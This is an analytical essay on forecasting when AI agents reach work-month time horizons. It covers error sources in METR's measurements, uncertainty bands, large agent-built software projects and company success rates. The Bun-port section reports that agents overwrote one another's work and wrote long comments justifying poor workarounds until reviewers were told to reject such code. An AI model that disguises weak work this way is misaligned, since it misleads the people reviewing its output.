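*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to estimate how long tasks take people without paying anyone to do them. It estimates a task's difficulty from which models pass it, then converts this into human time using tasks that people have already completed. This could make it much cheaper to add new benchmarks within the range of task lengths that people have timed. For a 100-hour task, though, it would have to extend the relationship between difficulty and human time beyond that range, and the forecaster is trying to check whether that relationship holds there.

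### Trends on other tests

Another approach is to measure time horizons on different kinds of task and see whether they grow at the same pace. In July 2025 Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR did this with nine existing benchmarks, covering fields such as mathematics, science questions and using ordinary computer programs. METR's claim that horizons have grown exponentially in other fields too, from different starting points, is based on this work. It was an early sign that the growth was not limited to METR's own tasks, although all the models compared are now well over a year old.

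Even if horizons in another field grow at a similar pace to those in software, AI may reach a horizon of one work-week there much earlier or later. If horizons in that field are 50 times shorter than in software, they are 5.6 doublings behind. With both doubling every 131 days, that field will reach any given horizon about two years after software does.

Computer security is a closer comparison, because METR's suite also includes security tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time an expert needs. At the end of 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models were doing better than its trend predicted.

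In the same publication, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. A horizon that doubles every eight months becomes 2.8 times as long in a year, while one that doubles every 4.2 months becomes about 7 times as long. A forecaster using the security trend as a cautious alternative to METR's would therefore have had to revise it within six months.

### How much agreement is worth

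The index, METR's software horizons, the nine-benchmark comparison and the hacking tests all show rapid exponential growth. This makes it unlikely that METR's trend comes from a quirk of its task suite or its human completion times. It also supports a doubling time of about four months for recent progress on software tasks that a program can check, though less strongly than four independent measurements would.

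The measures aren't independent because they test many of the same models. Companies also train these models in similar ways, using a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If this training raises test scores more than it helps with ordinary work, all the measures will be too optimistic. Suppose four estimates of the doubling time each have a standard error of 20 days. The standard error of their average is 10 days if their errors are independent, but about 18 days if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

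Most of these tests also favour verifiable tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence about tasks that require judgement. A model could improve at the same rate on all of them and still be poor at deciding what a customer needs or whether a design will be easy to maintain. Companies' records of their own researchers' tasks are a more independent check, and the horizons Naam derives from them are far shorter.

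## Setting the width of the uncertainty band

The range around a forecast date should reflect every sizeable source of error, but METR's published intervals mainly cover one, the choice of tasks.

The table below lists the main sources of error in a work-month forecast. The forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and uses a doubling time of 131 days, so without errors the crossing date would be June 2027. Most of the error sizes come from METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions and from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

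| Source of error | Known size | Shift in the work-month date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |
| Random noise in human times | top horizons about 30% too long (anywhere from 0% to 60%) | 2 months later (0 to 6) |
| Systematic error in human times | a factor of 2.3 either way | 5 months either way |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | horizons too short; counting them adds 28–47% | 1.5 to 2.5 months earlier |
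| Curve fitted to success rates | recent horizons up to 35% too long | up to 3 months later |
| Choice of models and data window | doubling time of 89 to 196 days | 5 months earlier to 8 months later |
| Shape of future growth | each doubling 20% shorter to 10% longer than the last | 4 months earlier to 2.5 months later |
| Outside shocks | unknown | at least as long as the disruption |

Some of these errors overlap, so adding them all up would exaggerate the total. For example, when METR corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results for noisy human times, four different curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Cutting the 12 hours by 35% for the curve and then by 30% for the noise would give only five and a half hours, because part of the same error would count twice.

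The choice of tasks matters so much because a few tasks near a model's limit largely decide its horizon. Without METR's public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes the five RE-Bench problems, on which the model did very well. Most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar case from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours but on none that take two to four, and the fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The post's objection is to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

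Occasional failures on very easy tasks can also inflate a model's estimated time horizon. The fitted curve flattens to account for them, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

Fitting the same slope for every model instead gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimate of about 8.4 hours. This method predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's standard curve did, which Fithian and Nguyen confirmed on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. So a forecaster has good reason to think the 12-hour figure is too high, and the band around it should extend further down than up.

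### What a published 95% interval covers

METR's bootstrap interval shows how much an estimate would vary if METR had drawn a different set of tasks from the same pool. It does not cover errors in the human times, the choice of curve, or possible differences between the whole pool and the work the forecaster cares about. For a doubling time, it also leaves out the choice of data window and any future change of pace, so an interval of 107 to 161 days describes the trend since 2023 rather than how long the next doubling will take.

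METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 suggests that its intervals may be too narrow. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, was only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that the interval should allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170, some of them revised. A partial change of tasks shouldn't usually move the estimate almost to the edge of the interval. This is only a hint, because the two fits also used slightly different sets of models.

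Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual horizons because the models' results are correlated, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the method's limits. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long. This level error raises the estimate of where the trend stands today without changing the doubling time.

Level errors are larger for 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The first is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The second is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length, which is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. For the newest model in the data, probably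 Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for the first and 5 minutes for the second, compared with METR's own figure of 42 minutes.

The gap between 5 and 110 minutes is four and a half doublings, or 19 months if each doubling takes 131 days. In the discussion under the post, METR said its method is closer to the second meaning. A statistician who works with METR also used that meaning, and his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. Until these analysts agree, a date for an 80% horizon needs a much wider band than one for a 50% horizon.

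### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although the measurements are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true time, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the noise, but many of the longest tasks have only an expert's guess.

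This noise doesn't cancel out at the top of the scale. Suppose METR's expert guesses that a task takes 30 hours. The task might really take 15 hours or 60, and 15 is more likely if the suite contains more 15-hour tasks than 60-hour ones. The longest listed times therefore tend to be too long, and so do the horizons of models that pass those tasks. METR estimates that correcting for this would cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a cut of 0% or 60%.

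ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This made the confidence intervals for individual horizons only 14% wider. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

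The 14% is small because it covers only random errors, many of which cancel across more than 200 tasks. A systematic error, such as hiring people who are all unusually fast, doesn't cancel.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows. Tom Cunningham of METR raised a related worry that a consistent error in the guesses for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

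METR argues that because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, even an error that grows with task length would hardly change the long-run trend. Such an error could still change a short-run trend substantially. Suppose the guesses for long tasks are 50% too high, so that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon should be 213 minutes instead of 320, while the earlier models' horizons are correct. The doubling time measured from GPT-2 would lengthen by less than 5%, but the doubling time measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5, would lengthen by about a third, from 113 days to 149. This bias therefore matters most to forecasters who rely on the recent, faster doubling times.

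*Think Fast* (2026) found the same contrast between uncertain levels and a steadier trend on a different kind of task. It measured time horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The horizons themselves were noisy, but the doubling time was robust to leaving out any one model or benchmark. It was still imprecise when the researchers added tasks with several steps, at 319 days with an interval of 155 to 612.

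### From errors to a date

The wait for a target is n × D, where n is the number of doublings left and D is the doubling time. If today's horizon is off by one doubling, the date moves by D days. If D is off by one day, the date moves by n days. When the two errors are independent, their variances add:

variance of the date ≈ D² × (level error in doublings)² + n² × (error in D)²

Both errors are standard deviations, and the square root of the result is the standard deviation of the date, in days. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the middle and 95% within two.

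For the work-month, n is 3.8 and D is 131 days. METR's 95% interval for D runs from 107 to 161 days, a width of 54 days. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the error in D is 13.8 days. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives a level error of 1.2 doublings. Treating this as one standard deviation is reasonable because it reflects the spread between people, and METR's figure for the scatter of single attempts is similar, a factor of about 2.2.

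- The level error contributes 131 × 1.2 = 157 days, or about five months.
- The doubling-time error contributes 3.8 × 13.8 = 52 days, or under two months.
- Together they give √(157² + 52²) = 165 days.

The 95% band around June 2027 therefore runs from July 2026 to May 2028. The level error accounts for 90% of the variance, so the band would shrink by only 5% even if METR knew the doubling time exactly.

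The large level error applies to a forecast of the hours that real people need, but it mostly cancels out in a forecast of the number on METR's website. If METR has timed a 16-hour task at 24 hours, the task counts as 24 hours both in today's horizon and when a later model reaches the target. The sampling of tasks still matters, and its factor of 2 at 95% confidence corresponds to a standard deviation of half a doubling, or 66 days. The total standard deviation falls by about half, to 84 days. A new task suite with different errors could restore some of the uncertainty that cancelled out.

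For distant targets, the error in D becomes larger than the level error, because it adds up with every doubling, while the level error shifts the date by the same amount at any distance. The next table gives the contribution of each in days. The last column uses the spread between METR's three windows (89, 131 and 196 days, equally weighted), which has a standard deviation of 44 days, instead of METR's interval for one window.

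| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | Level error | Error in D, one window | Error in D, three windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week | 1.7 | 157 | 24 | 77 |
| Work-month | 3.8 | 157 | 52 | 167 |
| Work-year | 7.4 | 157 | 102 | 325 |
| 100 work-years | 14.0 | 157 | 193 | 617 |

If METR's interval for the doubling time is right, the level error adds more uncertainty than the doubling time does for projects of up to about 16 work-years. If the forecaster is also unsure which window of data to use, the doubling time starts to add more at just under a work-month. For work-week projects the level error is larger in both cases, so more accurate estimates of how long the tasks take humans would improve those forecasts more than another year of trend data.

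### Building the band

By November 2026, press reports put the best models at about a work-week on TH2. A forecaster can start from that level, which is 2.06 doublings short of a work-month, and use early September 2026 as the models' release date. The forecaster first spreads probability over several doubling times. Here is one reasonable choice.

| Future pace | Doubling time | Weight | Work-month date |
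|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as METR's 2024–25 estimate | 89 days | 20% | March 2027 |
| As reported for TH2 | 110 days | 30% | April 2027 |
| As METR measured since 2023 | 131 days | 30% | end of May 2027 |
| Back to the long-run pace | 196 days | 20% | October 2027 |

There are serious arguments for the slow row. *METR Time Horizons*, written after TH1.1 came out, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning used up a larger share of computing power. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days, the same pace that press reports gave for TH2. The slowdown therefore hadn't appeared by November, so the slow row gets 20% here instead of half.

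With only two doublings left, a gradual bend in the trend changes the date by a few weeks, which these rows cover well enough. Distant targets need separate rows for different shapes of growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the TH1.1 results and found that they matched the past about equally well. Its dates for a one-month horizon look too late for 167 working hours and probably refer to a calendar month of about 730 hours, but the widths of its date ranges are still useful. A straight trend gave a 95% interval of 14 months, from March 2028 to May 2029. Including two accelerating curves moved the start of the range back to March 2027, widening it to 26 months. The fourth curve levelled off and almost never reached a one-month horizon.

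The second step adds the level error to every row. Half a doubling is a reasonable standard deviation for this error when forecasting METR's published figure. When forecasting the hours that skilled people really need, combining it with the 1.2 doublings from the human times gives a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings.

The forecaster then has to widen the band for events that no trend model covers. In November 2026, according to *AI #196*, share prices fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, and OpenAI proposed a measure companies could use to pace their progress. Nobody can calculate the effect of such events from time-horizon data. The example forecast includes a 25% chance of a six-month delay and a further 10% chance that the crossing never happens in the form the question describes.

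Combining all this gives the following percentiles. The 20th percentile, for instance, is the date by which the forecaster thinks the horizon has a 20% chance of reaching a work-month.

| Percentile | METR's published 50% horizon | Hours that skilled people really need |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | February 2027 | November 2026 |
| 20th | March 2027 | February 2027 |
| 50th | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| 80th | December 2027 | March 2028 |
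| Not in this form | 10% | 10% |

The slow row and the possible delay make both medians about three months later than the simple 110-day projection. The right-hand column also gives about a one-in-ten chance that the best public models had already crossed the threshold by November 2026.

The weights are guesses, but a forecaster who uses a single trend to avoid guessing still gives that trend a weight of 100%. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast came close to doing this. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recalls a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The median started from the long-run trend, with a small increase in case progress had sped up. Later that month, METR published its 131-day doubling time. At that pace, horizons would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to about 42 by the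 end of December, so Cotra's 80th percentile was roughly what METR's new central estimate implied. Giving the recent window more weight would have raised the median and widened the band.

Forecasters can't yet check whether bands like these are the right width. They would need a long record of resolved forecasts to count how often the outcome fell inside a stated 80% range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers reviewed, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until there is such a record, it is safer to make the bands too wide than too narrow.

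Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, which give different answers for different choices or events. In the example, if METR keeps measuring and nothing delays the companies, the median for its published figure is May 2027. With a six-month delay, it is November 2027. These two dates are more useful than a single median of July to someone deciding whether to support a pause or planning a budget around one.

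The forecaster should also state the rules fixed in the question, such as the success rate, whose hours count and how METR scores cheating. The type of task may matter most. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark and workplace horizons at 80% success equals five doublings, which is larger than any level error in the table of errors.

### Why the late tail is longer

In the left-hand column, the 20th percentile is a little over three months before the median and the 80th is more than five months after it. Part of this asymmetry arises because slowing the growth rate lengthens the doubling time by more than an equal speedup shortens it. A doubling time of 131 days is 2.8 doublings a year. If the true rate is equally likely to be one doubling a year higher or lower, the doubling time could be 96 days or about 204. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the wait for a work-month would be about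 four months shorter or nine months longer than the central estimate.

Most shocks also cause delays. A pause, a shortage of chips or a fall in investment can hold progress up for years, but a breakthrough can't bring the date forward to before today. A growth curve with a ceiling below the target never reaches it, and the past data are consistent with such a curve. Agents could still reach the target earlier than expected, especially if companies have much better unreleased models, and the fast row and the level error allow for that.

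The question may also stop making sense before anyone can answer it. METR changed its task suite twice in 2026, and a third suite might measure success without giving a single number of hours. METR might also find month-long tasks too expensive to time, or companies might keep their strongest models private. A forecaster who sets aside 10% for such outcomes cannot give an average date or a date for any percentile above the 90th. It is better to say so than to spread the full 100% over the years shown on the chart.

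## Checking the forecast against long projects already completed

The example forecast puts a time horizon of one work-month in about July 2027, but in May 2026 a team of AI agents finished a software project that its supervisor thought would have taken three engineers a year. A forecast has to be consistent with successes like this one. Because a time horizon depends on the success rate over many tasks, a forecaster who checks it against a single well-known success needs to know how much help the agents had and how many similar attempts failed.

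### Three large projects

Three engineers have described the best-known projects of 2026 in some detail. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, had agents rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in a different programming language. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had agents write a compiler, which turns source code into machine code. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had agents write a web browser for Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool. Sumner and Carlini work at Anthropic and used its models.

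| | Bun port | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | February 2026 | January 2026 |
| Model | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
| Agents at once | about 64 at peak | 16 | hundreds |
| Running time | 11 days | 2 weeks | close to a week |
| Cost | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | not given |
| Lines of code | about 1 million | 100,000 | over 1 million |
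| Estimated human time | 3 engineers for a year | weeks or months | months for a team |

The specification for the Bun port was the old program. Sumner asked for a file-by-file translation of its 535,496 lines from the Zig language into Rust, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version too. They make more than a million checks on each operating system.

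Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three files. He then ran about 50 agent workflows, which are loops of writing, reviewing and fixing. In the main one, an agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating all the code took about two days. Nothing compiled at that point, and the agents needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors. They then worked through the failing tests, and two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

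For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents, read their output and changed their instructions. Two minutes into the main run, agents sharing a copy of the code began undoing one another's work, and he had to ban the commands responsible. Later, agents wrote long comments to justify poor workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such code.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which Sumner's team has fixed. In one case, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The error got through a million checks, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this when he searched a copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

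Nobody timed people doing the same port, so the only human figure is Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year. He wrote the first version of Bun in a year and knows the code well, and his estimate assumes engineers who know it too. It comes to about 6,000 hours, or 36 work-months, and the agents cost $27.50 per estimated engineer-hour. Even if the estimate is three times too high, the port was a work-year of labour.

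Carlini's compiler started from a much looser specification. He asked for a compiler that depended on no other software, was compatible with the standard compiler GCC and could compile the Linux operating system, and he left most of the design to the agents. He spent most of his effort on tests and feedback. He found existing compiler test suites, and when new features kept breaking existing features, he added automatic checks to stop this.

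The compiler can compile Linux, the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 computers, because its own version of that code took up over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, are unreliable. It also produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations switched off.

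Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes often broke something else. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini doesn't estimate the human time, but says $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. The "weeks or months" in the table is Ajeya Cotra's rough estimate for projects of this kind. Counting lines of code wouldn't give a better estimate, because agents often write the same function several times. Carlini used one agent only to merge the duplicates.

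Cursor's browser is the weakest evidence of the three. Lin describes the goal only as building a browser from scratch, and writes mostly about how to organise the agents. He gives no test results or list of defects, and his "months" refers to large team projects in general. The agents processed trillions of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, compared with about 79 billion for Bun. *FastRender*, a page of notes named after the browser, says people didn't intervene after the agents started. If so, the agents had less help than those in the other two projects. Willison (2026) mentions trying the browser himself in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, so it does run.

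Lin also describes the agents taking more than three weeks to change the framework used in Cursor's own product. The new code passed the company's automatic tests but still needed careful human review when he wrote about it, so it's hard to count the project as completed.

### MirrorCode

To estimate a success rate, forecasters need a fixed set of tasks and a count of failures as well as successes. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, provides this for whole programs. Rein (2026) announced the first results in April in *MirrorCode*, and Epoch AI (2026) presented the full benchmark in June in *The Epoch Brief*. In each task, the agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. The programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools, and Epoch AI estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months.

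The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run to check how commands behave, but whose source code it can't read. It has no internet access or human help. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the new version's output matches the original's exactly on every test. On average, about a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the ones it has seen.

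The most widely reported result concerns gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. That range, 80 to 680 hours, spans three doublings, or about 11 months of progress at 110 days per doubling. The best rebuilt versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's rule. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, which seems fair because the failure involved a rarely used command for editing dates.

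The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score on MirrorCode, 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes MirrorCode's developers as saying that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the 56% figure applies to mid-2026.

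Some failures may have been due to the budget. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) notes that in the April tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was still making progress on harder programs when it reached its token limit. A single run of one of the largest tasks later took 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt and leaves out the small programs, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the original paper.

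The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they didn't seem to have memorised and failed on some they did seem to have memorised. Memory therefore probably isn't the main explanation for the models' successes, although it may have helped.

Scores on this kind of test may also rise faster than performance on other long projects, because researchers are building training environments for it. *ProgramGym* (2026), for example, describes one for agents that reproduce programs. It cites other benchmarks of long coding work, including NL2Repo-Bench, which tests whether agents can generate whole repositories, and LongCLI-Bench, which covers long command-line programming tasks.

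### Opus 4.6 on METR's longest tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the C compiler, had a more modest record on METR's ordinary tasks. TH1.1 had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Cotra reports on Planned Obsolescence that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

The model succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks (74%) and reliably on 4 (21%). If it succeeded half the time on each of the ten tasks it completed only unreliably, its average success rate over all 19 would be 47%, which is consistent with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

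Solving a task at least once is a weak test when METR runs each task six times. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. METR's repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual chance is lower.

### Why an agent can finish weeks of work with a horizon of hours

The line through Epoch AI's index scores puts the 50% horizon of Claude Fable 5, the model used for the Bun port, at 43 hours. Under Ord's constant-risk model, Fable 5's chance of completing a 6,000-hour project would be one half to the 140th power, or practically zero.

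Ord's model doesn't fit the Bun port, because the port was mostly many shorter tasks. Sumner's estimate averages about four hours for each of Bun's 1,448 files, which is well within the model's horizon, and different agents could work on different files. Fixing the program as a whole was harder to divide, but each failing test was still a fairly separate problem for an agent.

Cotra argues that longer projects are generally easier to divide, and suspects that many projects of several person-months consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size.

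But somebody has to divide the work, and Cotra thinks that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Bun's existing files already divided much of the work for Sumner. Carlini's 16 agents had no such division when they started compiling Linux, so they all kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest, so that each agent could look for faults in a different part. At Cursor, 20 agents with equal status slowed to the pace of two or three, and the work went better once Lin had some agents plan and others carry out the tasks.

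A large project also needs good tests, because small failure rates compound. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of a project's 100 parts right. Its chance of getting all 100 right on the first attempt is about one in five billion. If tests catch every mistake and the agent can try each part up to five times, its chance of finishing rises to 97%. If the tests miss one mistake in 20, the finished project will contain about one hidden fault on average. Such missed mistakes are why Carlini says the tests have to be nearly perfect, and how a port can pass a million checks and still have 19 regressions.

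A reference program makes such tests easy, because anyone can run the old and new versions and compare the results. It also removes most doubts about what the customer wants. Lee points out that in ordinary work, the goals may change during a project. Cotra notes that METR's own tasks aren't very precisely specified either. In February 2026, she thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, about eight times METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. A difference that large is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few examples with rough estimates of human time.

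### Selective reporting

People are much more likely to write about a project that worked than one that failed. Suppose companies try 20 projects as large as the Bun port, each with a 10% chance of success. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and the public will hear about that one. A reader who sees only that success can't tell whether such projects usually work.

Sumner didn't expect the Bun port to work and originally planned to spend a week testing the idea. If it had failed, he might have given up without publishing anything. Anthropic says that individual developers there migrated ten code packages in one month, with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. This suggests that Bun wasn't an isolated success, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many migrations developers attempted.

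Carlini gave the same compiler project to earlier models and reported their failures. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, produced one that could. This series is more useful to a forecaster than the final success alone because it compares different models on the same project. However, it covers only one project, and Carlini may have become better at setting it up.

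The choice of project also matters. Sumner's program had an excellent test suite, and he says he would never have ported it by hand. MirrorCode avoids selective reporting by counting every attempt on its list, but all its tasks come with an exact reference program, so its 56% figure can't be applied to projects without one.

### Which forecast questions these cases answer

These projects and benchmarks settle some forecast questions but not others.

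| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Have agents ported a program that would take people more than a work-month, with an engineer supervising them? | Yes, in May 2026 |
| Has an agent rebuilt a program that would take a person at least two weeks, without help and for under $5,000? | Yes if one failed test in 2,001 is acceptable; for gotree, no if every test must pass |
| Did the C compiler project produce a full replacement for GCC? | No |
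| Do agents succeed on half of METR's work-month tasks? | Open |
| Do agents complete 80% of ordinary multi-day projects at the first attempt and without help? | Open |

Whether METR's published 50% horizon reaches 40 hours by June 2027 depends on METR's task suite, so none of these projects can settle the question. Faisal's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish work-week tasks is much more relevant. It makes a yes likely if the report refers to METR's central estimate at 50% success and METR doesn't change the suite again.

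The question about OpenAI's own researchers also remains open. It allows no human help and at most $5,000 per task. The Bun port cost 33 times that much, and an engineer watched it. The cheaper MirrorCode runs meet both conditions, but a program checks their results, and the work has an exact reference that most company tasks lack.

None of the projects tests whether agents can decide what is worth building, because Sumner chose to port Bun and Carlini chose which features the compiler needed. METR's November update did test judgement, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

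Agents have therefore already completed a month-long port under supervision. For someone planning another, the useful forecasts are now of its cost, the number of regressions and the chance of failure. The Bun port doesn't require moving the July 2027 median for METR's work-month horizon earlier, because that horizon depends on how often agents succeed across a suite of tasks, most of which don't come with a finished program to copy.

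## Adjusting from test tasks to real work

The July 2027 median in the example forecast applies to METR's test tasks, so anyone forecasting when agents will finish multi-day projects at an ordinary company has to adjust it. METR already had this problem in mind when it proposed the time horizon in its first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Benchmark scores were rising fast, and nobody knew what they meant in practice. There was little evidence to base an adjustment on until the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Google published success rates for agents on their own staff's work, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

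### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The November report from OpenAI gives the share of its researchers' tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

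OpenAI says in its September report that it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of its researchers' sessions. It measured difficulty by an estimate of how long a person would take, and nobody timed people on these tasks. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could establish, and its graph omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI changed the method somewhat for November, according to Naam.

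Leaving out the uncertain cases probably removes many judgement tasks, which would make the agents look better than they are. But OpenAI's "researchers" include everyone in its research organisation, even people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Much of the work is ordinary software engineering, so the figures are more useful here than a reader might expect from the word "research".

Success rates depend heavily on whether human help is allowed. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If the two reports define success in the same way, the 13% that agents completed alone in March would be more than 26% with help. Allowing help also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system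 that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate.

Success also depends on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows cover narrower jobs.

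| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Agents' success rates range from 25% to 43% on jobs where they build something, which are the jobs most like a software project. These figures mix tasks of different lengths, so part of the spread may be because monitoring jobs are shorter.

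Naam reports that Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam reads the chart as showing an 80% success rate on tasks of around nine minutes. It covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam derives horizons of 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and nine minutes from Google's. His index-based 80% horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, which implies about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 for Google. These benchmark horizons presumably differ because the comparison uses each company's own models.

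At 131 days per doubling, a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, takes 22 months to close, and a 41-fold gap takes 23. Naam accepts that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, and that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If progress on real work followed the same trend two years behind, forecasters could add two years to their dates. His case against the forecasts therefore depends mostly on his claim that the gap is growing.

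The size of the gap is uncertain because the nine-hour figure is predicted from an index, not measured. The index-based predictions for Claude Mythos Preview were 1.5 to 1.8 times METR's measured 80% horizon. If the index overestimates newer models' horizons by the same factor, the gap falls from 33-fold to about 20-fold. The gap could also be larger. METR found in March 2026 that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, and a 100% increase would widen the gap to 66-fold.

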